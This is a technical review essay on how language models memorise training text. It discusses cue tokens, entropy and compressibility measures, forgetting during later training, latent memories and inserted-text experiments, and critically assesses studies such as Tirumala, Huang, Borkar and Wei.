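In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) put a unique number in front of every training example from a collection of Wikipedia articles and trained a model with 125 million parameters. Each number had to be a new token in the vocabulary, which makes the model larger, so they also trained a control model with the extra tokens in its vocabulary but not in its training text. The unused tokens alone made memorisation faster, which surprised the experimenters, and putting them in front of the examples made it faster still.

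Tirumala and colleagues suggest that names and numbers act as identifiers in ordinary text, citing their finding that a model with 355 million parameters learned to predict nouns, proper nouns and numerals noticeably sooner than verbs and adjectives. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with added numbers, because it concerns the tokens a model has to predict, whereas an identifier is part of the context it predicts from. A name can be quick to learn without being a useful cue. Their measure also counts a training token as memorised whenever it is the model's most likely prediction, so it includes names that the model could have predicted from an earlier mention in the same article.

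Changing the context and observing the output gives more direct evidence about cues. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) did this in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* with GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with public training data. They collected 442 passages of 100 tokens for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the last 50 exactly. They then replaced the first 50 tokens one at a time with random tokens. In one passage, replacing the word "email" reduced the number of correct tokens before the first error from 50 to 5, even though the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt.

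Not every token or passage behaved this way. On average, tokens near the end of the prompt had the most effect on the continuation. Replacing a single token changed memorised passages less than it changed the model's continuations of other passages, which suggests that many memorised passages can each be triggered by any of several cues.

Stoehr and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, each of which selects earlier tokens to draw information from. One head in an early layer attended mainly to the rarest tokens in each prompt, with a correlation of −0.97 between a token's frequency and the attention it received. These tokens are rare only relative to others in the same prompt, as "email" is next to "the" and "to". Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a passage's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest. This resembles Kajitsuka and Sato's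 construction, in which attention averages the tokens of a sequence into a number that identifies it.

The signature remains a hypothesis. Stoehr and colleagues inferred the head's importance from gradients and attention patterns, but a method that swaps internal signals between an intact and an altered prompt identified other components. Memorisation was also spread across many layers, and all the evidence comes from one small model.

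Morris and colleagues measured the link between rare words and memorisation by scoring each training text with TF-IDF, which is high when a text contains words found in few others. Among texts with some unintended memorisation, those with higher scores tended to have more of it. The text with the highest score, a sequence of Japanese words in a mostly English collection, was the third most memorised of 260,000, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. Of the twenty most memorised texts, 17 contained words in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

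Part of this correlation may come from how memorisation is measured. A text's unintended memorisation can't exceed its code length under the reference model, and rare words have long codes, so a text full of them can score higher. One token was enough to recover a whole text, which is better evidence than the correlation that a short cue can identify a continuation.

A rare word may be a good cue, but it does not guarantee memorisation, because the model still has to learn what follows it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) scores a text by how much better models predict it when they have trained on it than when they have not, much as Feldman's definition does for labels. Texts of intermediate difficulty scored highest. The hardest texts, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because models could not learn them well even when they trained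 on them.

*Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) reports that a training loss weighted by TF-IDF, which puts more weight on rare words, reduced verbatim memorisation of sequences planted in the training data. In one setting, the average score for verbatim overlap fell by 58%. A likely reason is that a word-for-word copy must also include the common words, which count for less under this loss.

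### When similar contexts help

Contexts need to be distinct only if their continuations differ. If every text that mentions York ends with "judge", then "York" is a sufficient cue however many such texts there are. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this argument for fine-tuning in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*. They expect a model to memorise less when similar openings have varied continuations, and more when an opening always has the same one.

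Li and colleagues fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 9,723 medical questions and answers. They gave the model the first 100 characters of each example and counted how many of the following words it got right before its first error. It got more words right for examples whose openings resembled other openings in the data. Li and colleagues take this as support for their view, but similarity between openings doesn't show whether the continuations were also similar. If the continuations differed, the result would be evidence against the idea that distinct contexts make memorisation easier.

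They also mixed 200 of the medical examples into a set of general instructions and trained on the mixture. The model's recall of some of the 200 differed greatly between the two training sets. Such differences are expected because a conditioning set depends on the other texts in the training data, but changing nearly all of those texts could also affect memorisation in other ways.

### Keeping the information constant

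Álvarez Lucendo used random sequences to test how much distinct tokens help. The models were small GPT-2-style transformers trained from scratch, one with a single layer and 6 million parameters and one with four layers and 24 million, not counting token embeddings. A sequence counted as memorised only if the model reproduced the whole continuation without error.

One experiment mixed 250 passages from Wikipedia with 250 random sequences. When the random sequences used only ten different tokens, the model memorised the Wikipedia passages first. With 10,000 possible tokens, it memorised the random sequences first. This is consistent with Speicher and colleagues' finding that models memorise higher-entropy strings faster. The thesis presents the result as a case in which entropy makes the wrong prediction, but it contradicts only the idea that more compressible text is always easier to memorise.

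Another experiment kept the amount of information in the prefix constant. Each of five data sets had 2,000 sequences, each with a random 240-bit prefix and a random 50-token continuation. The data sets differed only in how the prefixes packed their 240 bits into tokens. The last column of the table gives the expected number of other sequences with the same token at a given position.

| Possible prefix tokens | Prefix length | Bits per token | Other sequences with the same token |
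|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 2 | 500 |
| 16 | 60 | 4 | 125 |
| 64 | 40 | 6 | 31 |
| 256 | 30 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

The larger the prefix vocabulary, the faster the model memorised the continuations. Identifying one sequence among 2,000 takes about 11 bits, which requires at least six 2-bit tokens but usually only two 10-bit tokens. A single token from the largest vocabulary would be unique to its sequence only about 14% of the time, because two other sequences share it on average, although the thesis describes it as very likely to be unique.

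Prefix length is a possible confound, because prefixes with more distinctive tokens were also shorter, which left the model fewer positions to search. *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers* (2021) similarly found that memorisation was much easier with larger vocabularies in byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common method for splitting text into tokens. Larger vocabularies also make sequences shorter, and the paper conjectures that this is a very important factor.

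### Levels of conditioning

To test whether harder-to-find cues slow memorisation, Álvarez Lucendo built data sets with known conditioning sets. Each sequence has a prefix of 50 random tokens, then 50 tokens determined by a rule, which is a large table of arbitrary entries. For example, the token at position 61 might be 88 if the token at position 60 is 17 and the fifth token of the sequence is 42. The data sets are divided into levels by what one needs to know, besides the position, to look up the next token.

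| Level | Tokens that settle the next token |
|---|---|
| 0 | The previous token |
| 1 | The previous token and a hint at one fixed place in the prefix |
| 2 | The previous token and a hint whose place changes with the position |
| p | The whole prefix |

A program checked that no data set also satisfied the rule for a lower level. The main experiment used 6,000 sequences, 100 possible tokens and three random seeds. Both models memorised Level 0 first, then Level 1, then Level 2. The larger model memorised every level much faster, with smaller gaps between levels. For Level 2, it made little difference whether the hint's position followed a regular or random pattern.

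The order stayed the same with 500 to 24,000 sequences. Level 0 took about the same number of training steps throughout, while the other levels took longer as the number of sequences grew. Álvarez Lucendo attributes this to more sequences sharing each prefix token, which matters only if the model has to use the prefix.

Level 0 may also be easier because there is far less to memorise. With 100 possible tokens, the Level 0 table has at most 5,000 entries, one for each previous token at each of 50 positions, and adding sequences doesn't raise this limit. A table that also depends on a hint can have up to 500,000 entries. Álvarez Lucendo reports that single tokens were equally varied at all levels, but three-token sequences were much more varied at higher levels.

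Levels 1 and 2 are easier to compare fairly when the vocabulary is large. With 1,000 possible tokens and 6,000 sequences, nearly all of the 300,000 continuation tokens need their own table entries at either level, yet Level 2 still took longer. With 10,000 possible tokens, both levels took about 2,300 steps. On average, six other sequences share a given prefix token when there are 1,000 possible tokens, and 0.6 when there are 10,000. The hint's position may stop mattering once almost any prefix token is a good cue. This comparison is the best support in the thesis for the claim that finding the cue takes time, separately from storing what follows it.

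### K-arity

The thesis also measures how many prefix tokens the model has to combine. A data set has K-arity K if K prefix tokens, together with the position, determine each token of the continuation and no smaller subset of them does. In the three sentences about Ann and Bob, the job depends on both the name and the town, so K is 2. If each person had appeared only once, the name would have been enough and K would have been 1.

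In experiments with K equal to 1, 2 and 3, training took more steps at higher values. Here too, the harder data sets can require the network to store more, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible table entries by the vocabulary size.

Álvarez Lucendo attributes the delay to attention. An attention head's weights across all positions add up to 1, so a head that needs several tokens has to divide its attention among them. In one-layer models with hints at fixed places, the highest weight on a hint fell from about 0.60 when K was 1 to about 0.16 when K was 2. Splitting 0.60 evenly would have given each hint 0.30, so dividing the attention does not explain the whole drop. When K was 3, the pattern was noisy, and the model seemed to use other shortcuts.

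At Levels 1 and 2, the attention patterns also matched the rules built into the data. The models attended to a single position when the hint was fixed and to a changing position when it moved. But Álvarez Lucendo did not disable any attention heads to test whether recall depended on them, and acknowledges in the thesis that the patterns could be a result of memorisation rather than its cause.

### The same idea in natural text

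The thesis then tested for the same effects in natural language and found none. In one test, every passage in a set from Wikipedia had a unique token at the same place in its prefix. In a comparison set, no single place identified all the passages. The model memorised both sets at nearly the same rate, although the hypothesis predicts it would memorise the first faster.

Another test kept the continuations but used three sets of prefixes: the originals, translations of them, and translations with a unique identifier added at a fixed place. The learning curves largely overlapped. Translating passages into Latin or a mixture of languages made no clear difference either. Álvarez Lucendo also took 100 passages about US politics and added nine paraphrases of each. The model memorised these 1,000 texts at a similar rate to 1,000 unrelated passages, which suggests that similar meanings did not make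 passages harder to tell apart.

According to the thesis, these results are not evidence against the hypothesis, because ordinary text contains so many cues that adding or removing one changes little. This is plausible, since a natural 50-token prefix usually contains several words that few other passages in a small training set share, and the comparison set ruled out only a cue that was in the same place every time. The model's attention was also spread over many positions in the prefix rather than concentrated on the added identifier.

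But the explanation also makes the hypothesis less useful for natural text. If nearly every passage has plenty of short cues, the size of the conditioning set cannot explain why a model memorises one passage sooner than another. The thesis does not establish whether the effect is hidden in natural language or absent from it. A direct test would require estimating the K-arity of a real passage, and the thesis has no method for doing so.

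The null result also contrasts with Tirumala and colleagues' finding that unique numbers made Wikipedia text faster to memorise. They trained on about 103 million tokens. Any given word is likely to occur in many places in a collection that large, so a unique number might help more there than in the small data sets of the thesis. They also measured accuracy on single tokens, whereas the thesis counted only whole continuations without errors. Training on natural collections of increasing size, with and without identifiers, could show whether scale explains the difference.

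### Local knowledge

One can call a model's knowledge of a training text local when a short cue in the context is enough for the model to reproduce the continuation. The Japanese text that Morris and colleagues' model reproduced from one token is a clear example. Random strings also fit, except that the model needed information about roughly which letters were likely as well as the short cue.

"Local" refers to the context, not to a place in the network. In GPT-Neo, a single word in the prompt could determine whether the model reproduced a passage, but the parameters involved were spread over many layers. Local knowledge is also limited to the continuation of the cue. A model that has memorised "judge" as the continuation of the sentence about York can produce it without storing any other information about the town, the person or the job.

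## Why structured and repetitive text is reproduced more often

In experiments by Speicher and colleagues, models memorised random strings faster when the strings had higher entropy. The pattern seems to be reversed for ordinary text, since language models reproduce low-entropy passages, such as licences and lists of numbers, more exactly than varied prose. These results are compatible because speed of memorisation and exactness of output are different quantities. Neither measures how many bits a model has stored, and a model may need very few bits to reproduce a repetitive text perfectly.

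### Edit distance and entropy

*Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sampled up to 300,000 passages of 150 tokens from the training data of several open models. The researchers gave each model the first 100 tokens of a passage and let it generate 50 more. They then measured the edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the real continuation. They call this distance the "memorization score", although a higher score means less memorisation and 0 means an exact copy. They left out passages whose continuation largely repeated the prompt, since a model could copy those from the prompt.

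One study compared the edit distance between the model's output and the real continuation with the entropy of the real continuation, calculated from how often each token occurs in it. A continuation that repeats one token 50 times has an entropy of zero, and one with 50 different tokens has an entropy of log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. For single passages and OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, the correlation was about 0.6, meaning that the model tended to reproduce passages with more varied tokens less exactly.

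Huang and colleagues then pooled all continuations with the same edit distance and calculated one entropy for each pool, which gives at most 51 points per model. The correlation rose to 0.97 for OLMo-1B and 0.95 for the larger OLMo-2-7B. It was above 0.9 for most models, but only 0.81 for OpenLlama-7B. For OLMo-2-7B, the fitted entropy rises from under 4 bits for exact copies to about 11 bits for the outputs with the largest edit distance.

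### What pooling adds to the correlation

Huang and colleagues pool the texts because a single continuation has too few tokens to estimate entropy reliably. But the pooled entropy also reflects differences between the texts. If 1,000 continuations each repeat a different word 50 times, every continuation has an entropy of zero, but the pool has an entropy of about 10 bits. The entropy of a single continuation cannot exceed 5.6 bits, so at least about half of the 11 bits in the worst pools must come from differences between texts.

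The fitted entropy also depends on the size of the pools. Models reproduce few passages well, so the pools at small edit distances contain few texts and can't contain many different tokens. When Huang and colleagues reduced the whole sample to 250 passages, the fitted entropy for exact copies fell to about −6 bits, although entropy can't be negative. The fitted value for the best-reproduced texts rose to about 10 bits when they widened each pool to cover about ten edit distances.

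The pooled correlation was also high (0.965) for OLMo-2-7B on questions from LiveBench, a test set the model had not trained on. In one case the model came within two edits of the real text by continuing a table with more rows of zeros. An instruction-tuned version of the model reproduced none of the sampled training passages exactly, yet the correlation was still 0.955. Pooled entropy therefore seems to track mainly how predictable a text is, whether or not the model has seen it.

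The results of other checks are mixed. Within 16 groups of texts on similar topics, the pooled correlation for OLMo-1B was between 0.75 and 0.91, so the mixture of topics explains only part of the correlation. But when Huang and colleagues replaced entropy with the compression rate under zlib, a common program that shortens files by finding repeated strings, the pooled correlation for OLMo-2-7B was −0.26. The correlation of 0.6 is a better guide to single texts than the pooled figures, though it also doesn't separate memorisation from predictability.

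### Texts that several models memorise

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a text as memorised only if the model, given 50 tokens of it, outputs the next 50 exactly. The paper studies distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The teacher was a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a million web passages. The student had 1.4 billion parameters, as did a baseline model trained on the same passages without distillation.

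The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 706 passages that the student memorised, the teacher and the baseline had both memorised 676 (96%). Borkar and colleagues call such shared passages easy to memorise. The share was 70% to 88% in their other combinations of models and data. The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not.

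The easy passages compressed much better than a random sample of the others. Borkar and colleagues measure this by "zlib entropy", the size of the compressed text in bytes, which differs from the entropy that Huang and colleagues calculate. A classifier that used only this size and the teacher's predictions found every passage the student had memorised, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged had been memorised. But the test contained only three other passages for each memorised one. The full million contains about 1,400 for each, so at the same error rate the classifier would flag the 706 memorised passages and about 2,000 others that look easy to memorise but were not memorised.

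When Borkar and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same data, the three families memorised entirely different passages, although they agreed closely on which texts were compressible. If the passages were so predictable that any competent model could complete them, the families should have overlapped heavily. Compressibility therefore narrows down the candidates but doesn't determine which of them a model will memorise. Borkar and colleagues attribute that to differences between the families, such as how they split text into tokens. Differences in tokenisation also put the 50-token cut at different places in a passage, so the models were not tested on quite the same task.

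### What "low redundancy" means

*Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite, that about 79% of the samples memorised by Pythia models had low redundancy. It describes low-redundancy text as having tokens that carry unique, unpredictable information. On that reading, models would be more likely to memorise varied text than repetitive text.

Their formula does not match this description. For a text in which token v has frequency p(v), with a vocabulary V, it is

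Re = 1 − (1/log₂|V|) Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so subtracting the sum adds the entropy. Redundancy therefore rises with entropy in this formula, while in the usual definition it falls. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 4.15 to 4.45, which fit neither version, since the printed formula can give only values between 1 and 2 and the usual one only values between 0 and 1. The averages could plausibly be plain entropies in bits, because a prompt of 32 tokens can have an entropy of up to 5 bits. If so, "low redundancy" means low entropy, and the 79% were the more repetitive samples, which agrees with the other two studies. The abstract also describes more redundant content as more memorable, which adds to the doubt.

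Even if the description is right and the formula is wrong, the two findings may not contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues measured the redundancy of the prompt, while Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of the continuation. Zhang and colleagues also count a sample as memorised if the model gets more than half of the adjacent token pairs right, which is a much looser standard than an exact copy.

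### Unusual prompts and predictable continuations

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, examined texts for which Pythia models, given 32 tokens, output the next 32 exactly. They measured the predictability of prompts and continuations separately. Memorisation was more likely when the continuation was predictable, for all kinds of text. It was also more likely when the prompt was unpredictable, except for texts that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern. They suggest that an unusual prompt often precedes only one continuation and so works as an index to it. A memorised continuation would count as predictable in any case, because they measured predictability with the trained model itself, but this does not explain the result for prompts.

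A high-entropy prompt can therefore make the continuation easier to reproduce, while high entropy in the continuation itself can make it harder. Each letter in a random string is both something to predict and part of the cue for later letters, and the more distinctive cues seem to have affected the speed of memorization more than the added difficulty of prediction did.

A model can continue a text with a simple pattern, such as "Go Go Go" or a numbered list, even if that text was never in its training data. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, completed such patterns almost as well as the largest, with 12 billion. Exact reproduction of such a text is therefore very weak evidence that the model has stored it.

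### A record with five random digits

Most structured text combines a pattern with some details that the pattern doesn't determine. Suppose a set of medical records uses a template of 60 tokens, of which 55 are always the same and five are random digits. For a model that has learned the template, each further record adds

5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 16.6 bits

A sequence of 60 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 60 × 11 = 660 bits, about 40 times as many as the digits of one record. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a million parameters could hold the digits of about 217,000 records but only about 5,450 of these sequences.

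This calculation leaves out the information needed to tell the records apart. If they differ only in their digits, a prompt taken from the template fits all of them, so each record also needs an identifying token, such as a patient number, which the model has to connect with the right digits. Picking out one record among 100,000 takes another 16.6 bits, though a network may not need to store that many for each record. A record therefore takes fewer bits to store than a random sequence but may be harder to retrieve, because almost any two tokens of a random sequence are enough to identify it.

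The number of correct tokens is a poor guide to the number of stored bits:

| What the model has stored | Bits specific to the text | Correct tokens out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The template only | 0 | 55 or 56 |
| The template and this record's digits | 16.6 | 60 |
| Half of a random sequence | 330 | 30 |
| A whole random sequence | 660 | 60 |

If a model had stored only the template and filled in the digits at random, its output would be within an edit distance of 5 from the record. Huang and colleagues' measure would therefore rate the record as almost completely memorised, even though the model had stored nothing specific to it. A test that requires an exact copy would avoid this mistake, because the chance of getting all five digits right is one in 100,000. But it would count the record and the random sequence as equally memorised.

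### Learning the template before the details

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, made a similar calculation for models they had trained. Their artificial language has 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Each sequence has one token from each category. Five categories always appear in the same order, and the sixth comes either first or last. Encoding a sequence without knowing the pattern takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. Knowing the pattern reduces this to 20.93 bits, with one bit for the position of the sixth category and log₂ 10 bits for each token.

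Learning the template therefore saves 14.51 bits on every sequence, including new ones. Any larger saving on a training sequence must come from information about the training data. Early in training, the code lengths of training and held-out sequences fell together towards 20.93 bits. The smallest of three transformers stayed near that value for a million steps. In the two larger ones, the code length later fell below 20.93 bits for training sequences and rose above it for held-out ones. The larger models learned the template first and stored details of particular sequences afterwards.

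Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that the choice of measure can reverse which kind of text appears more memorised. They trained language models on strings from artificial grammars with high or low entropy. One measure counts a string as memorised when the model's loss on it falls below a fixed threshold. Another, which they call contextual memorisation, requires the loss to fall below the lowest loss the model would reach on that string if it were trained only on the other strings.

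Ghosh and colleagues compared the measures at the point in training where the model did best on new strings. With a threshold of 0.2, the model had memorised none of the strings from the high-entropy language and nearly all of those from the low-entropy language. By the contextual measure, it had memorised nearly all the high-entropy strings and only some of the low-entropy ones. The threshold is easier to meet for predictable text, while the contextual measure subtracts what the model could have predicted anyway, much as a reference model does for unintended memorisation. Calculating the contextual measure exactly takes a lot of computation, so in most experiments Ghosh and colleagues estimated the comparison value from held-out strings of similar frequency.

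### Medical facts as triplets and paths

In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) tested whether models memorise facts better when the facts are connected. They used SNOMED, a large database of medical concepts and the relations between them. They trained some small transformers on separate triplets, each with a concept, a relation and a second concept that the model had to predict. They trained others on paths through the database, where the model predicted each concept from everything before it.

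The models learned the paths faster and more completely than the triplets. They stopped improving within 150 passes over the data and got more than 99% of the predictions right, even with 100,000 paths. With 100,000 triplets, they got only about 88% right after 500 passes. Almost all the models fell short by the same amount regardless of size, so a lack of capacity can't be the reason. Changalidis and Härmä don't explain the shortfall.

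The figures for one-layer models follow a simple pattern. The last column of the table shows the number of errors expected if errors grew with the square of the number of triplets, scaled to match the largest set.

| Triplets | Correct | Errors | Errors if proportional to the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,874 | 126 | 118 |
| 50,000 | 46,939 | 3,061 | 2,940 |
| 100,000 | 88,240 | 11,760 | 11,760 |

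Clashes between randomly chosen triplets would grow in this way, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the size of the set. Two triplets clash when they have the same concept and relation but different answers, so no model can get both right. Changalidis and Härmä say that they kept only one answer for each combination, but some clashes may have remained, for example between different concepts with the same name. Those triplets would have lacked a token to tell the concepts apart, which the earlier steps of a path could have supplied.

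The paths' advantage may therefore have little to do with structure making facts easier to store. Different paths can also run through the same relation, which gives the model more chances to learn it. The counts are also hard to interpret, because Changalidis and Härmä describe paths of four to six concepts, which should require at least three predictions each, but report only about 1.7 predictions per path.

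### Copies of the same text

Repetition within a text is easy to confuse with repetition of the whole text across the training data, because licences, website menus and scripture are often formulaic and also occur in many documents. Prashanth and colleagues found that most of the texts the Pythia models reproduced exactly had at least six copies in the training data. Each additional copy made memorisation more likely up to about five copies, after which more copies made little difference.

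Huang and colleagues did not separate texts by their number of copies, so copies alone could produce part of the correlation they found between low pooled entropy and exact output. A thousand copies of one varied passage have a pooled entropy of at most 5.6 bits, while a thousand different passages can have far more. If models reproduce the copied passage better, the correlation will appear even though the passage is not repetitive.

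Borkar and colleagues state that their training set contains no duplicate sequences, which would rule out the simplest version of this problem. But the Pythia models had already trained on another large collection of text, where the same standard passages could have occurred. Removing exact duplicates also leaves near-copies that differ only in a name or a date. Prashanth and colleagues found legal and religious texts even among the memorised passages with few exact copies, and they suspect these were slight variations on common passages.

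Ghosh and colleagues followed three strings from a low-entropy language, controlling how often each appeared in the training data. The loss on the most frequent string fell below the threshold after 6 passes, on the next after 10 and on the rarest after 12. The order was reversed under the contextual measure, because the most frequent string shared more of its grammar rules with other strings. The model could predict that string well without training on it, so it had to predict it even better before the string counted as memorised.

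## What later training erases and what it leaves

When a language model stops reproducing a text after further training, the information about that text may still be in its parameters. Suppose a model gives the correct next digit of a PIN a probability of 0.40, more than any other digit. After further training, the correct digit has a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.35. A test that takes the most likely token at each step now gets the wrong digit, and one early error can lead to more errors in the rest of a long text. But the correct digit has a code length of 1.7 bits, compared with 3.3 for a random guess, so the model has kept about 80% of the bits it had stored about the digit.

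Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured the change in output and the loss of stored information separately. Their models first learned an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several alternative expansions, then trained further on texts that omitted half of the expansions. The models soon almost stopped producing the omitted expansions, but for much longer they could still use one that appeared in the context to predict what came next. Their internal representations of the omitted expansions changed only after orders of magnitude more training.

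The time until the models stopped producing the deleted expansions was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until the representations changed was proportional to 1/η². Tripling the learning rate therefore made the output change about three times sooner and the representations about nine times sooner. Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how the parameters move. After t steps in a constant direction, the parameters have moved a distance proportional to ηt, but after t random steps the distance is proportional only to η√t. On this account, steps in a consistent direction change the output, while accumulated random steps slowly degrade the representations.

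A model trained on English and French behaved similarly when it was trained further on English alone. It stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, but if French text returned to the training data soon enough, it recovered French at once. These experiments concern rules and languages, which very many texts support, whereas the content of a single text has far less support.

Learning something new does not always cause forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models forgot much less when training also kept their predictions stable on text like their original training data, even if the model had generated that text itself. This worked only when the model had enough spare capacity. Most of the models had at most 46 million parameters, and the experiments did not directly measure stored information.

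### Texts that return

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for stored but hidden information about single texts. They chose texts that appeared only once, early in the training of two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, and excluded any that a compression program could shorten by 20% or more. At intervals during later training, they gave the model 32 tokens of each text and measured the edit distance between its output and the text's next 64 tokens.

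The models reproduced very few of these texts. For those few, the edit distance rose and fell without a clear trend. Some outputs were more than 50 edits away from the real text after 10,000 training steps, then came within 10 edits during the next 10,000 steps, although training had not included the text again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories.

They tested whether the texts had been in the parameters all along by adding a little random noise to every parameter. They did this 200 times for each text and kept the best output. The noise brought back latent memories, but not texts the model had failed to memorise or had not yet been trained on. Choosing the best of 200 outputs requires knowing the real text, but the choice can supply at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. At 3 bits per token, a 64-token continuation contains 192 bits, so nearly all the information in a recovered text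 must have come from the model.

Sampling 200 outputs at each of four levels of randomness, without changing the parameters, did not reliably recover the texts. They could still be stored, because even at a code length of one bit per token, a sampled continuation of 64 tokens would have only a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being an exact copy. The latent memories also had a much lower loss than the other texts, so by code length the model still retained them.

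It is less certain that this information came from a single encounter. Duan and colleagues removed texts that shared a run of at least 30 tokens with another training text, but looser copies could remain. One example is an automatic notice from a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Later checkpoints (saved copies of the model) produced a different wording of the notice, which suggests that the training data contained other versions. Duan and colleagues also chose the latent memories differently from the comparison texts. They selected latent memories because the model later came close to reproducing them, which favours predictable texts. A stricter comparison would use unseen texts that the model later came equally close to reproducing.

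Similar text can also make a hidden text reappear. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted email addresses, each occurring once. They could not extract some addresses soon after the model trained on them, but could later. They then removed later passages containing names from those addresses and repeated that part of the training. This time, only 10 of the 177 addresses that had become extractable did so again. Duan and colleagues' filter would not have caught overlaps as short as a name, so some of their texts may have returned for the same reason.

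### Conflict with other training data

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined which parts of training help a model keep a text and which work against it. They split each training step into contributions from individual training texts and from weight decay. A contribution u changes the loss on text x by

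−‖Φ(x)‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ(x), u)

where Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the step. The three factors are how sensitive the loss on x is to changes in the parameters, how far the contribution moves them, and how well the two directions agree. A positive cosine, or alignment, means that the contribution lowers the loss on x.

Self-alignment is the cosine between a text's gradient and the update that text causes. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, it would be 1 for every text. The Pythia models were trained with a version of Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter and so turns the update away from the gradient. When self-alignment is high, a step of a given size on a text lowers the loss on that text more.

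Eichin and colleagues compared 32 texts from each of four groups. They counted a text as memorised if the final model could continue it exactly for 32 tokens. The table shows approximate averages for Pythia-1B during most of training.

| Texts | Copies in training data | Self-alignment | Alignment with other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, duplicated | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative |
| Memorised, rare | Up to 5 | 0.25 | Near zero |
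| Not memorised | Both ranges | 0.18 | Near zero |

Updates from other data kept raising the loss on the duplicated texts, and so did weight decay. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model needs many copies of these texts because it has to keep relearning them. They suggest that rare memorised texts occupy directions in parameter space that other training hardly affects.

This explanation is plausible, but Eichin and colleagues chose the rare texts in the study because the final model could reproduce them. Rare texts that the model learned and then lost would be in the group that was not memorised. That group also had almost no conflict with other data, so a lack of conflict can't be enough to make the model retain a text. The decomposition also relies on simulated updates at saved checkpoints. It leaves out momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later steps, and estimates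 Adam's rescaling because the original values are not available.

For memorised texts, self-alignment was highest in the feed-forward layers and in the lower part of the model. The conflict between duplicated texts and other data was also strongest in the lowest four layers. Other data and weight decay both caused less forgetting in larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Tirumala and colleagues also found that larger models forget less.

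Setting far less than 0.1 per cent of the parameters to zero stopped Pythia-1B from reproducing any of the memorised texts, while the loss on the comparison texts rose by less than 0.1. Most of these parameters were in attention layers, and in models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. This does not prove that the texts were stored in the attention layers, because a head that finds the cue for a text may be necessary for reproducing it even if the feed-forward layers hold the content, as they do in Kajitsuka and Sato's construction.

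Eichin and colleagues also could not reproduce 10–20% of the texts that an earlier study had listed as memorised by the same models. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and they suspect the cause was small numerical differences between computer systems. If so, a text can fail a test of exact copying even when the model has had no further training.

### Frequency, corpus size and order

In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues avoided studying only survivors by choosing the texts before training. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed documents that already contained the inserted texts, so they knew how many copies of each there were. The insertions made up only 0.08%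 of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised almost every kind of text less well. Wei and colleagues conclude that retention depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus, though two corpus sizes are too few to show that only this ratio matters. A text with 64 copies in 100 billion tokens occurs about once every 1.6 billion tokens, and it would need 320 copies to occur as often in 500 billion. If other data gradually overwrite a text, this ratio should matter, because it determines the average gap between copies and how long ago the model last trained on one. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than the smaller ones.

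When the texts appeared in training also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with a billion parameters, inserting the same texts during only one part of each model's training. When the insertions came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained with the texts spread throughout. The probability that the models assigned to passages with 256 copies rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then fell. This fall in the probability of the whole text is better evidence of forgetting than a failure to reproduce it exactly.

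Texts inserted late have an advantage because less training follows them and the remaining steps are smaller. The Hubble experiments don't separate these two effects. The learning rate had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by the start of the last quarter of training. If Luo and colleagues' inverse-square relation also applied to single texts, noise would need 16 times as many steps to do the same damage at that rate as at the peak.

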